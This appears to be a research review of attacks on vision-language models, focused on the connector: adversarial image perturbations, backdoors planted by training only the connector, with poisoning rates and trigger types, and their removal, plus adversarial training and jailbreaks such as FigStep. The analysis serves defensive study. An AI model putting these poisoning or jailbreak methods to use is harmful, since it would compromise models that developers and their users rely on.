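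The size of the disturbance at the connector is a poor guide to whether an attack will work. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) examines 500 image pairs in which an attack changed the model's answer. The visual tokens after the connector had changed by only 5.7% of their length, about a seventeenth of the 97% estimated for LLaVA, though the models and attacks differ. Text tokens deep in the language model had changed by 2.6%. The paper takes the smaller figure as a sign that the attack acts mainly on the visual representation. But text tokens also carry the question, which is the same in both runs, so they should change less wherever the failure occurs. Neither figure can show what makes an attack succeed, because the 500 pairs include no failed attacks for comparison.

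### Evidence from patching

Patching could test the claim about layers 15 to 18 directly, but Arokiaraj and colleagues write that it was not technically feasible with their code. Other researchers have patched vision-language models, mostly using non-adversarial images. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits objects, their attributes or the relations between them. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) swaps one image for another with a different meaning, such as a puppy for a goat.

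In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pictures each that conflict with what the model expects, such as a blue banana. During each run, they copied in vectors from a run on a normal picture, such as a yellow banana. Copying the vectors at every position in one layer changed the answer to match the normal picture, for example from "blue" to "yellow", in 60% to 84% of cases. Copying only the vector at the last position, a common method for text-only models, did so in at most 1% of cases.

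The larger figures are less impressive than they look. With the same question in both runs, copying every position simply turns the rest of the run into the yellow-banana run. The informative result is the split by type of token. Copying only the image tokens reproduced 97% to 100% of the full effect in the LLaVA models and all of it in the largest models. The share was 81% for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 and 70% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. Copying only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. At the layers tested, the colour was still stored mainly in the image tokens. (Patching the last position suits a different question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) does so while keeping the image fixed and changing only the prompt.)

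Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that these models encode the blue banana's colour correctly and fail later. The difference between the model's internal representations of the blue and yellow bananas was about as large when it wrongly answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue", and classifiers could read the colour equally well in both cases. This is good evidence that a language model can override intact visual information. Attacked images are different, because in LLaVA the attack badly damages the visual tokens themselves.

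When they tried to correct InternVL2's answers, adding a direction that favours the visible colour improved accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3 but by at most 0.3 points at layer 26, around where "blue" overtakes "yellow" in the readout. The layer where a readout changes may therefore be a poor guide to where the answer can still be changed. The reversal at layers 15 to 18 in the coconut study could likewise be the effect of something that happened earlier.

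*Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) examines how colour gets from the image tokens to the answer in LLaVA. When the question asks for the colour of a dog, attention heads in the deep layers match the word "dog" to the image patches that show one and copy the colour from those patches. An attack could therefore change the stored colour or disrupt the match. Activation patching could distinguish the two by restoring the clean vectors only in the matching step or only in the copying step.

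To test the role of the language model, a researcher could pair successful and failed attacks that moved the connector's output equally far towards the target. Copying clean image tokens into successive layers would then show at which layer each attack takes effect. If removing the contributions of layers 15 to 18 made the failed attacks succeed, that would confirm that those layers had been suppressing them.

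Some researchers have intervened on attacked images for other purposes. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) studies images that carry hidden instructions for the model. It replaces a short run of visual tokens with zeros, checks whether the attack still works, and repeats this along the whole sequence. In most places the attack's success rate hardly changed, but in a few it fell sharply, so the attack depends on a small subset of the tokens that the language model receives. Replacing those tokens with the corresponding ones from the clean image would be a better test, because a vector of zeros is an unusual input. Neither test would show whether the encoder or the connector had corrupted the tokens.

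In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested a feature inside a robot-control model, π0.5, that became active when an adversarial patch was in view. The model completed 54.4% of its tasks without an attack and 26.0% when the patch appeared ten times per attempt. Suppressing the feature whenever a detector found the patch raised completion to 32.4%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. The gain was similar or smaller in their other tests. The feature reliably indicated the attack, but most of the harm evidently did not come from it.

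## Planting a backdoor by training only the connector

Unlike the attacks described so far, planting a backdoor changes the model's weights. An attacker can do this without access to the model, because developers often collect their training data from the web or obtain it from outside firms. The attacker may only need to add some examples that pair an image containing a trigger with an answer the attacker chose. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the test images don't contain the trigger.

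The connector is exposed because developers often retrain it and leave everything else frozen. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a second route, in which the attacker trains a connector and publishes it. Some developers download the encoder and the language model from official sources but take the connector from a third party. In the attack Wang and colleagues tested, the poisoned connector's weights had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those of a clean one.

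Tampering with the larger parts is easier to notice. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) points out that a defender can compare a public encoder or language model with its official release. The same comparison would reveal changes to the connector, but those are not suspicious because the developer meant to retrain it.

Many developers update the language model along with the connector, and so does *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks. A backdoor learned that way could be in either part, so testing the connector alone requires freezing the language model too.

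### What the connector can learn by itself

*ProjLens* (2026) reports this test on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers added about one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and trained only the connector. They planted four backdoors, each in a separate copy of the model:

- Targeted refusal makes the model decline to answer.
- Malicious injection adds a fixed sentence to an otherwise normal caption.
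- Perceptual hijack replaces the caption with a description of an unrelated picture.
- Jailbreak makes the model comply with harmful requests.

The table shows how often each trigger worked, along with scores on two general benchmarks. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image.

| Backdoor | Type of trigger | Success | MathVista | POPE |
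|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | – | – | 24.3 | 80.2 |
| Targeted refusal | noise over the whole image | 91.8% | 21.9 | 80.9 |
| Malicious injection | coloured patch | 98.3% | 23.9 | 79.2 |
| Perceptual hijack | icon | 97.0% | 23.9 | 82.2 |
| Jailbreak | artistic style | 82.0% | 17.7 | 62.5 |

The models also improved on clean images from their training tasks. In the refusal case, accuracy on VQA v2 rose from 57.9% to 66.7%. A developer looking at these results would think the training had succeeded.

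The jailbreak model is the exception, with large losses on both benchmarks, but the backdoor may not have caused them. On clean images, the original model gave harmless responses to only 25% of the harmful requests, while the trained model did so for 99%. The clean examples evidently taught the model to refuse, and this narrow training may have hurt its performance on ordinary questions. Training a connector on the clean examples alone would test this, but the only comparison is with the original model. The jailbreak's 82% success rate is also not far above the original model's compliance rate of about 75% on these requests without a trigger.

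Two smaller triggers failed, with a smaller patch working 1.5% of the time and faint noise confined to a small area working 7.65%. To find out why, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish triggered images from clean ones using the average of the connector's output tokens. Its F1 score was between 0.71 and 0.98 for the four successful backdoors, but only 0.19 and 0.56 for the two failures. They conclude that a backdoor works only if the connector learns to separate the trigger from the rest of the image.

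Their classifier could have missed a small trigger, though, because averaging over 576 patches almost erases the signal from any one of them. It also used only the connector's output, so it can't show whether the encoder had already lost the trigger. If the frozen encoder barely encodes a tiny patch, training the connector can't make it a reliable trigger.

### How the backdoor works

The researchers subtracted the connector's original weights from its trained weights, separately for each of its two layers. They then applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components:

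ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far the input points along v, multiplies that by the singular value σ, and adds that amount of u to the output. The components are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. The largest accounted for only about 20% of the weight change in three of the backdoors, and for less than half in the jailbreak. It might have dominated if training had added one simple rule, such as "trigger in, refusal out".

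The researchers also did not find dedicated trigger neurons. For the refusal backdoor, they measured how often and how strongly the units between the connector's two layers activated, and the distributions were nearly the same for clean and triggered images. This is good evidence against a large group of trigger neurons but weaker evidence against a small one, because a few units among 4,096 would hardly change the distributions.

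The pattern was clearer in the connector's output, where all the visual tokens had shifted along nearly the same direction, whether or not the image contained a trigger. The researchers measured this shift by passing each image through both the trained and the original connector and subtracting one set of tokens from the other. The similarity of the direction between images was at least 0.9 for the refusal backdoor and above 0.99 for the other three. The logit lens linked the refusal direction to words such as "I", "m" and "given", which all occur in the attacker's refusal sentence.

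The size of the shift varied from token to token. It closely followed the norm (the length) of the encoder's vector for that patch, with a correlation above 0.95. Roughly,

shift of token p ≈ k · ‖E(x)ₚ‖ · d

where d is the shared direction, with length 1, and k is a constant for the image.

For example, suppose d is (0.6, 0.8) and k is 0.05. A patch vector of length 20 shifts its token by 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, or (0.6, 0.8). If a trigger raises that patch's length to 60, the token shifts by 3 units, or (1.8, 2.4). A language model that refuses once a token has moved 2 units would answer the clean image and refuse the triggered one.

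In this example the clean token has already moved halfway to the threshold. That matches another of the results. On clean images, the average per-word probability of the attacker's refusal sentence rose from 13% to 51%, although the model still answered normally. (This doesn't mean that it was close to refusing half the time, because the later words of a stock sentence are easy to predict once the earlier ones are given.)

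According to *ProjLens*, triggers work by changing the norms of some patch vectors. The correlation only weakly supports this, because it would probably appear without a backdoor too. In a connector with a single matrix, the shift is ΔW times the patch vector, so doubling the vector doubles the shift whatever the training was for. LLaVA-1.5's two-layer connector should behave similarly. The shared direction could also come from ordinary learning, such as picking up the style of the new captions. The refusal words are evidence against this, but only for one of the four backdoors.

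A more direct test would be to lengthen a clean image's patch vectors to match those of a triggered image, without changing their directions. If norms set off the backdoor, the model should refuse.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, planted six kinds of backdoor in LLaVA-1.5-7B, again through the connector, and made the missing comparison with a connector trained only on clean data. The singular values of the weight change were almost the same with and without a backdoor. So the spread-out weight change in the earlier study isn't a paradox, because training on any new task would produce most of it.

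The backdoored weight changes differed from the clean ones in direction. Yang and colleagues compared the five main input directions of each backdoored change with those of its clean counterpart. Most were within 30 degrees of a clean direction, but in all six cases one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing that direction lowered the attack's success to about zero. Keeping only that direction restored little of the attack, so the backdoor also depends on the connector's ordinary learning. Because these are directions in the layers' inputs, the result suggests that the connector responds to a triggered vector's direction as well as its length.

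### Removing it

The first study also tried to remove its backdoors by subtracting the largest components of the weight change, one to five at a time, from one layer. The table shows the best score from any of these deletions. The scores before and after deletion appear to be for images with the trigger, since they are far below the trained models' scores on clean images. Refusal is scored by accuracy, injection and hijack by CIDEr (here on a scale where 1 equals 100 in earlier sections), and jailbreak by the share of harmless responses.

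| Backdoor | Before deletion | Best, first layer | Best, second layer | Clean images, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 6.01% | 70.49% | 70.49% | 66.67% |
| Malicious injection | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Perceptual hijack | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Jailbreak | 28.91% | 86.91% | 53.32% | 99.22% |

Deleting two components from either layer is enough to restore accuracy in the refusal case. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 183 questions, so the difference between 70.49% and 66.67% means little. Adding the three largest components to both layers of a clean connector recreated the refusal backdoor with a success rate of 75.4%, while adding only the largest one had no effect.

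Deletion barely improves the CIDEr score against malicious injection, but this doesn't show whether the backdoor survived, because deletion also removes what the connector learned about captioning. The original model, with no backdoor, scored only 0.24 on clean images from this dataset. A score of 0.33 could come from a model that still adds the attacker's sentence or from one that has lost its captioning training. Counting how often the sentence appears would show which explanation is right.

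*Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for six older attacks, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and a model that discards less important visual tokens to save computation. The same removal method cut the success rate to 0% for two attacks and 1.3% for a third, but two others still worked 17% and 29% of the time. TrojVLM, the sixth, still worked 90.49% of the time. It inserts a phrase into an otherwise normal answer, much like malicious injection, but this can't fully explain the result because VLOOD, the attack that fell to 1.3%, also inserts its phrase, according to the paper.

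Yang and colleagues' method is more selective because it removes only the direction that clean training would not have produced. A defender normally has no clean-trained connector for comparison, but can approximate one by training the original connector on a few clean examples. After two training steps, the suspicious direction found with this approximation had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the one found using a fully trained clean connector.

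Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired the connector differently in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*. They planted the same six kinds of backdoor in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, with success rates between 90.6% and 99.9%, so the vulnerability isn't limited to LLaVA's simple MLP. They then found the connector's output channels where small disturbances did the most harm on clean images, and reset them to their original weights. This lowered every attack's success rate to 1.7% or less. When attackers simulated the whole repair during training, their success rate after the repair was still at most 2.94%.

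Their results support the finding that the backdoor is not confined to one part of the connector. In Qwen3-VL, resetting channels in only the first layer of the mergers left attack success rates of 83% to 98%, and resetting channels in only the second left 31% to 67%. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen channels also often weakened the backdoor substantially. On LLaVA captioning, for example, it cut one attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.7%, though another attack still worked 34% of the time. Restoring the whole connector removes any backdoor in it but also discards what the model learned, and Qwen3-VL's caption score fell from above 120 to 69.

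Further training on clean data is less dependable. Liu and colleagues tested it against a patch-triggered backdoor in LLaVA-1.5, using COCO captions, and the attack still succeeded 99.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0% after clean training, with the same type of attack, model and dataset. The result probably depends on how each group trained the model, so a developer can't assume that a round of clean training has removed a backdoor.

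### Is the connector easier to corrupt than the other parts?

These experiments show that changing the connector is enough to plant a reliable backdoor, but none compares this with changing the other parts. Two studies came close to training each part separately on the same poisoned data, and neither found the connector to be the most effective place for one.

In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) replaced the captions of 92 out of 9,198 images with a jailbreak prompt, so that LLaVA-1.5-7B would learn to associate those images with the prompt. They then trained either the connector or four layers of the language model. With the more effective of two prompts, the attack succeeded 22.3% of the time when they trained the connector, compared with 44.7% for the first four layers, 65.2% for the middle four and 44.9% for the last four. They conclude that the backdoor forms mainly in the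 language model.

The unmodified model complied with 21.6% of the harmful requests without any attack, so the connector-only attack had even less effect than its success rate suggests. With the other prompt, the connector-only attack reached 8.8%, the same rate as a model trained on clean data. The connector seems to have learned almost nothing from the poisoned examples.

That is hard to reconcile with the 82% jailbreak on the same model, but the tasks differ. The later study poisoned a share of the data about ten times as large and used a visual style as the trigger, whereas Tao and colleagues' model had to memorise particular photographs and link them to a long text. A connector may be good at turning a visible pattern into a fixed shift but poor at storing such associations.

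In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) compared all three parts, but in a model that takes speech as input. The model has an audio encoder, a small convolutional connector and a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The trigger was a short sound. One backdoor replaced the transcription with a fixed sentence, and the other made the model label the speaker's emotion as angry. They used a poisoning rate of 5% for transcription and 7.5% for emotion, whichever part they trained.

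| Only part trained on poisoned data | Transcription backdoor | Emotion backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model | 0.0% | 57.1% |

The encoder was the easiest part to corrupt, followed by the connector. Planting a backdoor didn't require corrupting the connector, though. When Fortier and colleagues kept a clean connector frozen and trained the other two parts on poisoned data, the backdoors succeeded 98.7% and 96.3% of the time.

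Fortier and colleagues ranked the connector and the language model in the opposite order from Tao and colleagues. One reason may be that Fortier and colleagues trained the language model only through small added matrices, while they retrained 15 of the encoder's 24 layers directly. The parts therefore differed in their capacity to learn, even with equal poisoning. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment on images before applying its ranking to vision-language models. Ideally, they would find the smallest share of poisoned data needed to plant a reliable backdoor in each part.

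The connector might still take the fewest computing resources to corrupt. A small one like LLaVA-1.5's needs much less memory to train than the language model. But training it saves less computation than its size suggests, because every training example still requires a forward and backward pass through the frozen language model.

Checking the connector alone would not make a model safe. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an image can trigger a backdoor planted in the language model through text, even when the encoder and connector are untouched.

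Fortier and colleagues also tested how well backdoors survive when someone reuses a poisoned part. They took each part from a fully poisoned system, froze it and trained the other two on clean data. The transcription backdoor disappeared in every case. The emotion backdoor still worked 63.5% of the time when the reused part was the encoder, but only 19.1% when it was the connector and 17.2% when it was the language model. For three of the four tasks they examined, a connector retrained on clean data brought the vectors for triggered recordings almost back to their clean values, even though the encoder was still poisoned.

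## Hardening each part in turn

Hardening the connector alone may also undo some of the damage from attacks on pixels. If vision-language models fail mainly at the connector, hardening it should improve their answers under attack more than hardening the encoder or the language model would.

### Choosing what to train

Adversarial training nests one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, q, y), of max over x′ of L(θ; x′, q, y)

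Here L is the model's error in predicting the correct answer y to question q, θ is the weights being trained, and x′ stays within the perturbation budget. For each batch of images, the developer holds θ fixed and uses PGD to look for the x′ that most increases L, then adjusts θ to lower L on those perturbed images. With three PGD steps, each update takes about four forward and backward passes through the model instead of one.

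θ can cover the encoder, the connector, the language model or any combination, and the choice limits what training can achieve. Suppose an encoder turns every image into a single number, 1 for a clean cat and −1 for a clean dog, and an attacker can move this number by up to 1.5. Attacked cats then range from −0.5 to 2.5 and attacked dogs from −2.5 to 0.5. An output of 0 could come from either animal, so no connector or language model can classify it reliably.

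If training the encoder reduces the largest movement to 0.8, attacked cat images stay above 0.2 and attacked dog images below −0.2. A language model that answers "cat" only above 0.5 still makes mistakes, but training the connector or the language model can now correct them by moving the threshold to 0. If the largest movement is only 0.4, attacked cat images stay above 0.6 and the later parts need no extra training. So hardening the connector should be useless with a very fragile encoder, helpful with a moderately robust one and unnecessary with a very robust one.

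### Hardening only the encoder

Most work on this kind of defence trains the encoder alone and then puts it into an existing model. An early method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to match attacked ImageNet photographs with the right class names. Its training objective compares only the directions of vectors, so training can change their lengths arbitrarily. LLaVA's connector also uses the lengths, so it may receive inputs unlike any it was trained on.

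Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out that retraining the connector could solve this problem. Their own method, FARE, avoids it by using a different loss:

L(x) = max over x′ of ‖E(x′) − E₀(x)‖²

E₀ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays frozen, and E is the copy being trained. The loss pulls E's output for an attacked image towards E₀'s output for the clean one. Because the target is fixed, E can't lower the loss by giving every image the same vector. E's outputs for clean images also stay close to E₀'s, so the existing connector and language model still work. Training takes two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

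Schlarmann and colleagues trained the encoders in the table with a budget of 4/255 and tested them at the same budget with an ensemble of end-to-end attacks. They did not change either model's connector or language model.

| Model | Encoder | COCO captions, clean → attacked | VQA v2, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | 115.5 → 3.1 | 74.5 → 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TeCoA | 88.3 → 35.3 | 63.2 → 31.7 |
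| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FARE | 102.4 → 40.9 | 68.3 → 30.5 |
| OpenFlamingo 9B | CLIP | 79.7 → 1.1 | 48.5 → 0.0 |
| OpenFlamingo 9B | TeCoA | 66.9 → 21.6 | 44.8 → 21.3 |
| OpenFlamingo 9B | FARE | 74.1 → 22.8 | 46.1 → 21.0 |

With the FARE encoder, LLaVA's caption score under attack rises from 3.1 to 40.9, although its connector was never trained on attacked images. OpenFlamingo, which compresses image features with a perceiver resampler, also improves. Under attack, it keeps 31% of its clean caption score, compared with 40% for LLaVA, but on VQA v2 the two models keep nearly equal shares of their clean scores, 46% and 45%. A compressing connector therefore doesn't consistently limit the benefit of a better encoder.

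FARE's loss applies to CLIP's summary vector, which LLaVA's connector doesn't use. FARE therefore protects LLaVA indirectly, and a loss on the patch vectors might protect it better.

Sim-CLIP, another method from 2024, passes a clean image and its attacked version through two copies of the encoder with shared weights and trains the copies to produce matching outputs. Its results are close to FARE's. Researchers still use the same general approach. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning CLIP's encoder once, then replacing the original encoder with it in models such as LLaVA.

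### Using the model's answers to train the encoder

FARE's training doesn't test whether the language model can use the repaired vectors. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) also changes only the encoder, but trains it as part of a small vision-language model whose language model has 450 million parameters. The small model describes a clean version and an attacked version of each image. Training makes the first description more probable for the clean version and the second less probable for the attacked version. A further loss term makes the first description more probable for the attacked version as well.

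They then move the AdPO encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B. With a training budget of 2/255 and a test budget of 4/255, the model scores 47.6 on COCO captioning, compared with 31.0 with a FARE encoder trained at the same budget. On clean images it scores 115.3, almost the same as the original model's 115.5. At a test budget of 16/255, AdPO scores 20.2 and FARE 8.2.

Liu and colleagues also trained the whole small model instead of only its encoder. This lowered the score from 73.6 to 72.3 on clean images and from 52.3 to 50.4 on attacked ones. They attribute the loss to poorer transfer. One possible reason is that the small model's connector and language model learned part of the correction, which was lost when only the encoder moved to a new model. The comparison therefore tests how to train a reusable encoder, and doesn't show how a hardened connector would perform in the model it was trained for.

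Their results on other models bear more directly on the connector. After AdPO training, BLIP-2 kept 66% of its COCO caption score under attack, Qwen2.5-VL kept 63% and InternVL3.5 kept 64%. BLIP-2 has a Q-Former, while the other two models' connectors merge each group of four neighbouring patches into one visual token, so their output still grows with the number of patches. If Q-Formers added a serious weakness of their own, an end-to-end attack should have exploited it, and BLIP-2 should have kept much less of its score than the others. The three models also have different encoders and language models, which could hide a small effect of the connector, but a large effect seems unlikely.

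### How much a better encoder can do

FARE and Sim-CLIP keep the new encoder close to the original CLIP. Malik and colleagues argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that this limits how robust the encoder can become. They built versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B around encoders that other researchers had trained on attacked images without this restriction. They then trained the connector and language model in LLaVA's usual two stages, using only clean images.

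The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. The attack is an ensemble of end-to-end attacks with a budget of 8/255. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on attacked web images and their captions, and is the same size as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder. AdvXL-H is larger and had further adversarial training on ImageNet classification. ViT-B/16 is smaller and was trained only on ImageNet.

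| Encoder | Captions, clean → attacked | Questions, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34 → 1.09 | 54.55 → 0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 → 11.18 | 46.37 → 13.12 |
| FARE | 87.56 → 13.03 | 48.54 → 14.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.33 → 7.26 | 36.60 → 10.12 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.89 → 32.93 | 44.58 → 21.28 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 → 41.57 | 51.9 → 25.92 |

Replacing CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L raises the caption score under attack from 1.09 to 41.57 and lowers the score on clean images by only about 4 points. Both versions use the same connector design, trained only on clean images, so an ordinary MLP connector can evidently pass on most of the benefit of a robust encoder. This encoder is still far from a complete fix, because the model loses more than half its caption score under attack.

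The measured robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Under a single APGD attack at the same budget, FARE scores 38.98 on captions, three times its score under the ensemble. AdvXLCLIP-L falls less, from 64.1 under the single attack to 41.57 under the ensemble. Its lead over FARE is similar in points under both attacks (about 25 and 29), but the ratio of its score to FARE's doubles from 1.6 to 3.2 under the ensemble.

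Malik and colleagues describe FARE both as part of the standard two-stage comparison and as a "plug-and-play" baseline. If they plugged it in without retraining the connector and the language model, some of the gap between FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L could come from the lack of retraining. But retraining alone isn't enough to outperform FARE on attacked images, since the version with ViT-B/16 also went through both stages and did worse.

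They attribute AdvXLCLIP-L's success to large-scale adversarial training on images with text. The weak result for ViT-B/16 is poor evidence for this, because that encoder is smaller and saw much less data. A better comparison is AdvXL-H with AdvXLCLIP-H, which lacks AdvXL-H's further ImageNet training. Under attack on COCO, the model scores 57.23 with AdvXLCLIP-H and 43.90 with AdvXL-H. On clean TextVQA images, it scores 42.26 with AdvXLCLIP-H and 20.96 with AdvXL-H. Training for classification evidently damages features that a language model needs, especially for reading text.

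A simple test can identify a promising encoder before it is connected to a language model. Malik and colleagues trained a single matrix to map each encoder's output onto CLIP's, then measured how well the mapped output matched attacked images with class names. The large encoders with image-text pretraining did best, as they later did inside LLaVA. The matrix, which is about as simple as the first LLaVA's connector, preserved much of the encoders' robustness without adversarial training of its own.

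### Hardening the parts after the encoder

Malik and colleagues then ran the opposite experiment. They froze the encoder and trained the connector and the language model on attacked images during LLaVA's second stage. The attack used three PGD steps with a budget of 4/255, and its loss was the error in the model's answer. They trained the language model with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights. The table shows scores on clean images and under the ensemble attack at 8/255.

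| Encoder | Second stage | Captions, clean → attacked | Questions, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ordinary | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.5 → 0 |
| CLIP | adversarial | 54.8 → 0 | 36.5 → 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | ordinary | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9 → 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | adversarial | 92.1 → 43.5 | 49.4 → 30.2 |

Adversarial training nearly halves the clean caption score with CLIP and provides no protection. With the robust encoder, it raises scores on attacked images by 1.9 points for captions and 4.3 for questions, but slightly lowers scores on clean images.

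This matches the one-number example. If attacks on CLIP make different images produce overlapping vectors, training the later parts can't separate them, and the model may do best by relying less on the image. Captions of clean images would then get worse too. With a robust encoder, the vectors overlap less, and the later parts can learn to correct some mistakes.

The training procedure could also have caused the failure with CLIP. Leaving the weights unchanged would have given better captions on clean images and no worse ones under attack, so training didn't find the best available weights. A different learning rate, or a budget that grows gradually during training, might have worked better. More PGD steps probably wouldn't help much, at least with the robust encoder, where five steps gave slightly lower scores under attack than three.

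The parts also received unequal amounts of training. AdvXLCLIP-L was adversarially trained on a huge collection of web images, while the connector and language model had a single round of instruction tuning. FARE is a fairer comparison because it needs only two passes through ImageNet. It raised LLaVA's scores under attack by about 12 points on captions and 14 on questions, whereas training the connector and language model around the original CLIP raised neither.

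None of these runs limits adversarial training to the connector. The closest uses it in both of LLaVA's training stages, the first of which trains only the connector. With the robust encoder, this run's caption score under attack was 42.0, compared with 43.5 when only the second stage was adversarial. Its question-answering score under attack was 30.7, compared with 30.2. Hardening the connector early therefore gained almost nothing, though adversarial training in the second stage could have already provided the same benefit.

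A direct test would be to freeze CLIP and the language model, train only the connector on attacked images, and then run the ensemble attack. The loss should keep the connector's outputs for attacked images close to the original connector's outputs for clean ones, as FARE does for the encoder. Repeating the test with AdvXLCLIP-L would show whether the extra 1.9 and 4.3 points came from the connector or from the language model.

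Training the encoder further during the second stage lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, although performance on clean images improved slightly. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers need to preserve the robust features the encoder has already learned. The encoder may be the most useful part to harden, but a brief round of adversarial training on the whole model can undo some of that hardening.

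### A jailbreak study with the opposite result

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, report that training the connector helps more than training the encoder. They call their method ProEAT in this version of the paper and E2AT in a later one. In its connector-only form, PGD looks for an image x′ that changes the connector's output as much as possible, and training then reduces the change:

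L(x) = ‖C(E(x′)) − C(E(x))‖²

The tests used two kinds of jailbreak against LLaVA-1.5-7B. FigStep writes a harmful request as text inside a picture. The query-relevant attack pairs a question with an image related to a harmful subject. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer and the accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a set of ordinary questions about images.

| Version of LLaVA | FigStep | Query-relevant | LLaVA-Bench accuracy |
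|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 32% | 55% |
| FARE encoder | 34% | 25% | 50% |
| Adversarially trained connector | 4% | 16% | 53% |

On these numbers, the connector is clearly the better part to harden. But neither attack makes small changes to pixels, which are what FARE is meant to resist. A FigStep picture is an unusual image that the attacker made from scratch, so it has no clean version for the encoder to recover. FARE should encode the harmful request just as the original encoder does, so its small improvement is expected.

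Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful prompts, first with an unmodified image and then with one perturbed by up to 16/255. The perturbation raised the number of successful jailbreaks from 14 to 25 with the ordinary CLIP encoder, but only from 13 to 16 with FARE, a robust encoder. FARE therefore blocked most of the perturbation's effect but hardly changed how often the model complied without it. With AdPO's encoder, 8 jailbreaks succeeded in both conditions, so encoder training can sometimes also reduce compliance with harmful prompts when the image is unmodified.

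### Why might training the connector stop FigStep?

Lu and colleagues' connector loss uses no harmful requests or refusals, so their large improvement on FigStep must come from something other than the model learning to refuse.

The trained connector may pass on less detail. Unlike FARE's loss, this one has no fixed target, because the outputs for the clean and attacked images both change during training. A connector that gave every image the same output would therefore have a loss of zero. With such a connector, LLaVA would be safe from FigStep because it couldn't read the request. The 53% accuracy on ordinary questions suggests that the trained connector doesn't give every image the same output, but it doesn't measure how well the model reads text.

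Other results make a partial loss of reading ability plausible. When Lu and colleagues raised the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 and then 16/255, FigStep's success rate fell from 23% to 4% and then 0%. Malik and colleagues found that adversarially trained encoders often read clean text poorly. On TextVQA, FARE scored 31.0 and ViT-B/16 scored 9.80, compared with 42.86 for CLIP. FARE's loss of reading ability was evidently not enough to stop FigStep, whose text may be easier to read than that in TextVQA's photographs.

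Alternatively, training may have moved the visual tokens into a region where the language model is more likely to refuse. The refusal backdoor described earlier shows that changing only the connector can have this effect. Asking the trained model to transcribe FigStep pictures would help distinguish the two explanations. If it transcribes them correctly but still declines the requests, the change to the connector has affected when the model refuses. Testing it on harmless requests in the same format would show whether it now refuses pictures of text in general.

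The ranking of the parts also depends on the model. In mPLUG-Owl2, hardening the encoder cut FigStep's success rate from 32% to 4%, the same rate that connector training reached in LLaVA. In Bunny, a smaller model, it cut the rate only from 42% to 38%. Lu and colleagues suggest that mPLUG-Owl2 is easier to protect because its developers trained the encoder along with the other parts.

Their full method trains the connector and the language model together, using refusals as the target answers to harmful prompts. For LLaVA, the main results show success rates of 18% for FigStep and 0% for the query-relevant attack, but another table shows 7% and 27% for what appears to be the same setup. The accuracy of the connector-only version is also uncertain, because one table lists 53% and another lists 57.7% alongside identical attack success rates. These differences are too large to rely on the exact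 figures.

In an experiment on Bunny, FigStep succeeded 32% of the time without the connector's part of the joint training. With that part included, it succeeded 0% to 23% of the time, depending on the number of attack steps used during training. This suggests that the connector helps resist FigStep, but the number of attack steps mattered nearly as much.

Lu and colleagues' results and Malik and colleagues' results can therefore both be right. In the captioning tests, the attacker computes gradients through the finished model, and the defence succeeds only if the model still describes the image correctly. The FigStep test uses pictures fixed in advance and counts any harmless answer as a success for the defence, even a wrong or confused one, so a connector that loses detail can do well on it while doing badly on captions.

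Lu and colleagues tested their full method against three attacks adapted to it. The attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time on the original LLaVA, but only 2% to 8% of the time once the method was applied. This is much stronger evidence of resistance to jailbreaks than the FigStep result, but it doesn't show how much of that resistance comes from the connector, because the language model was also trained to refuse.

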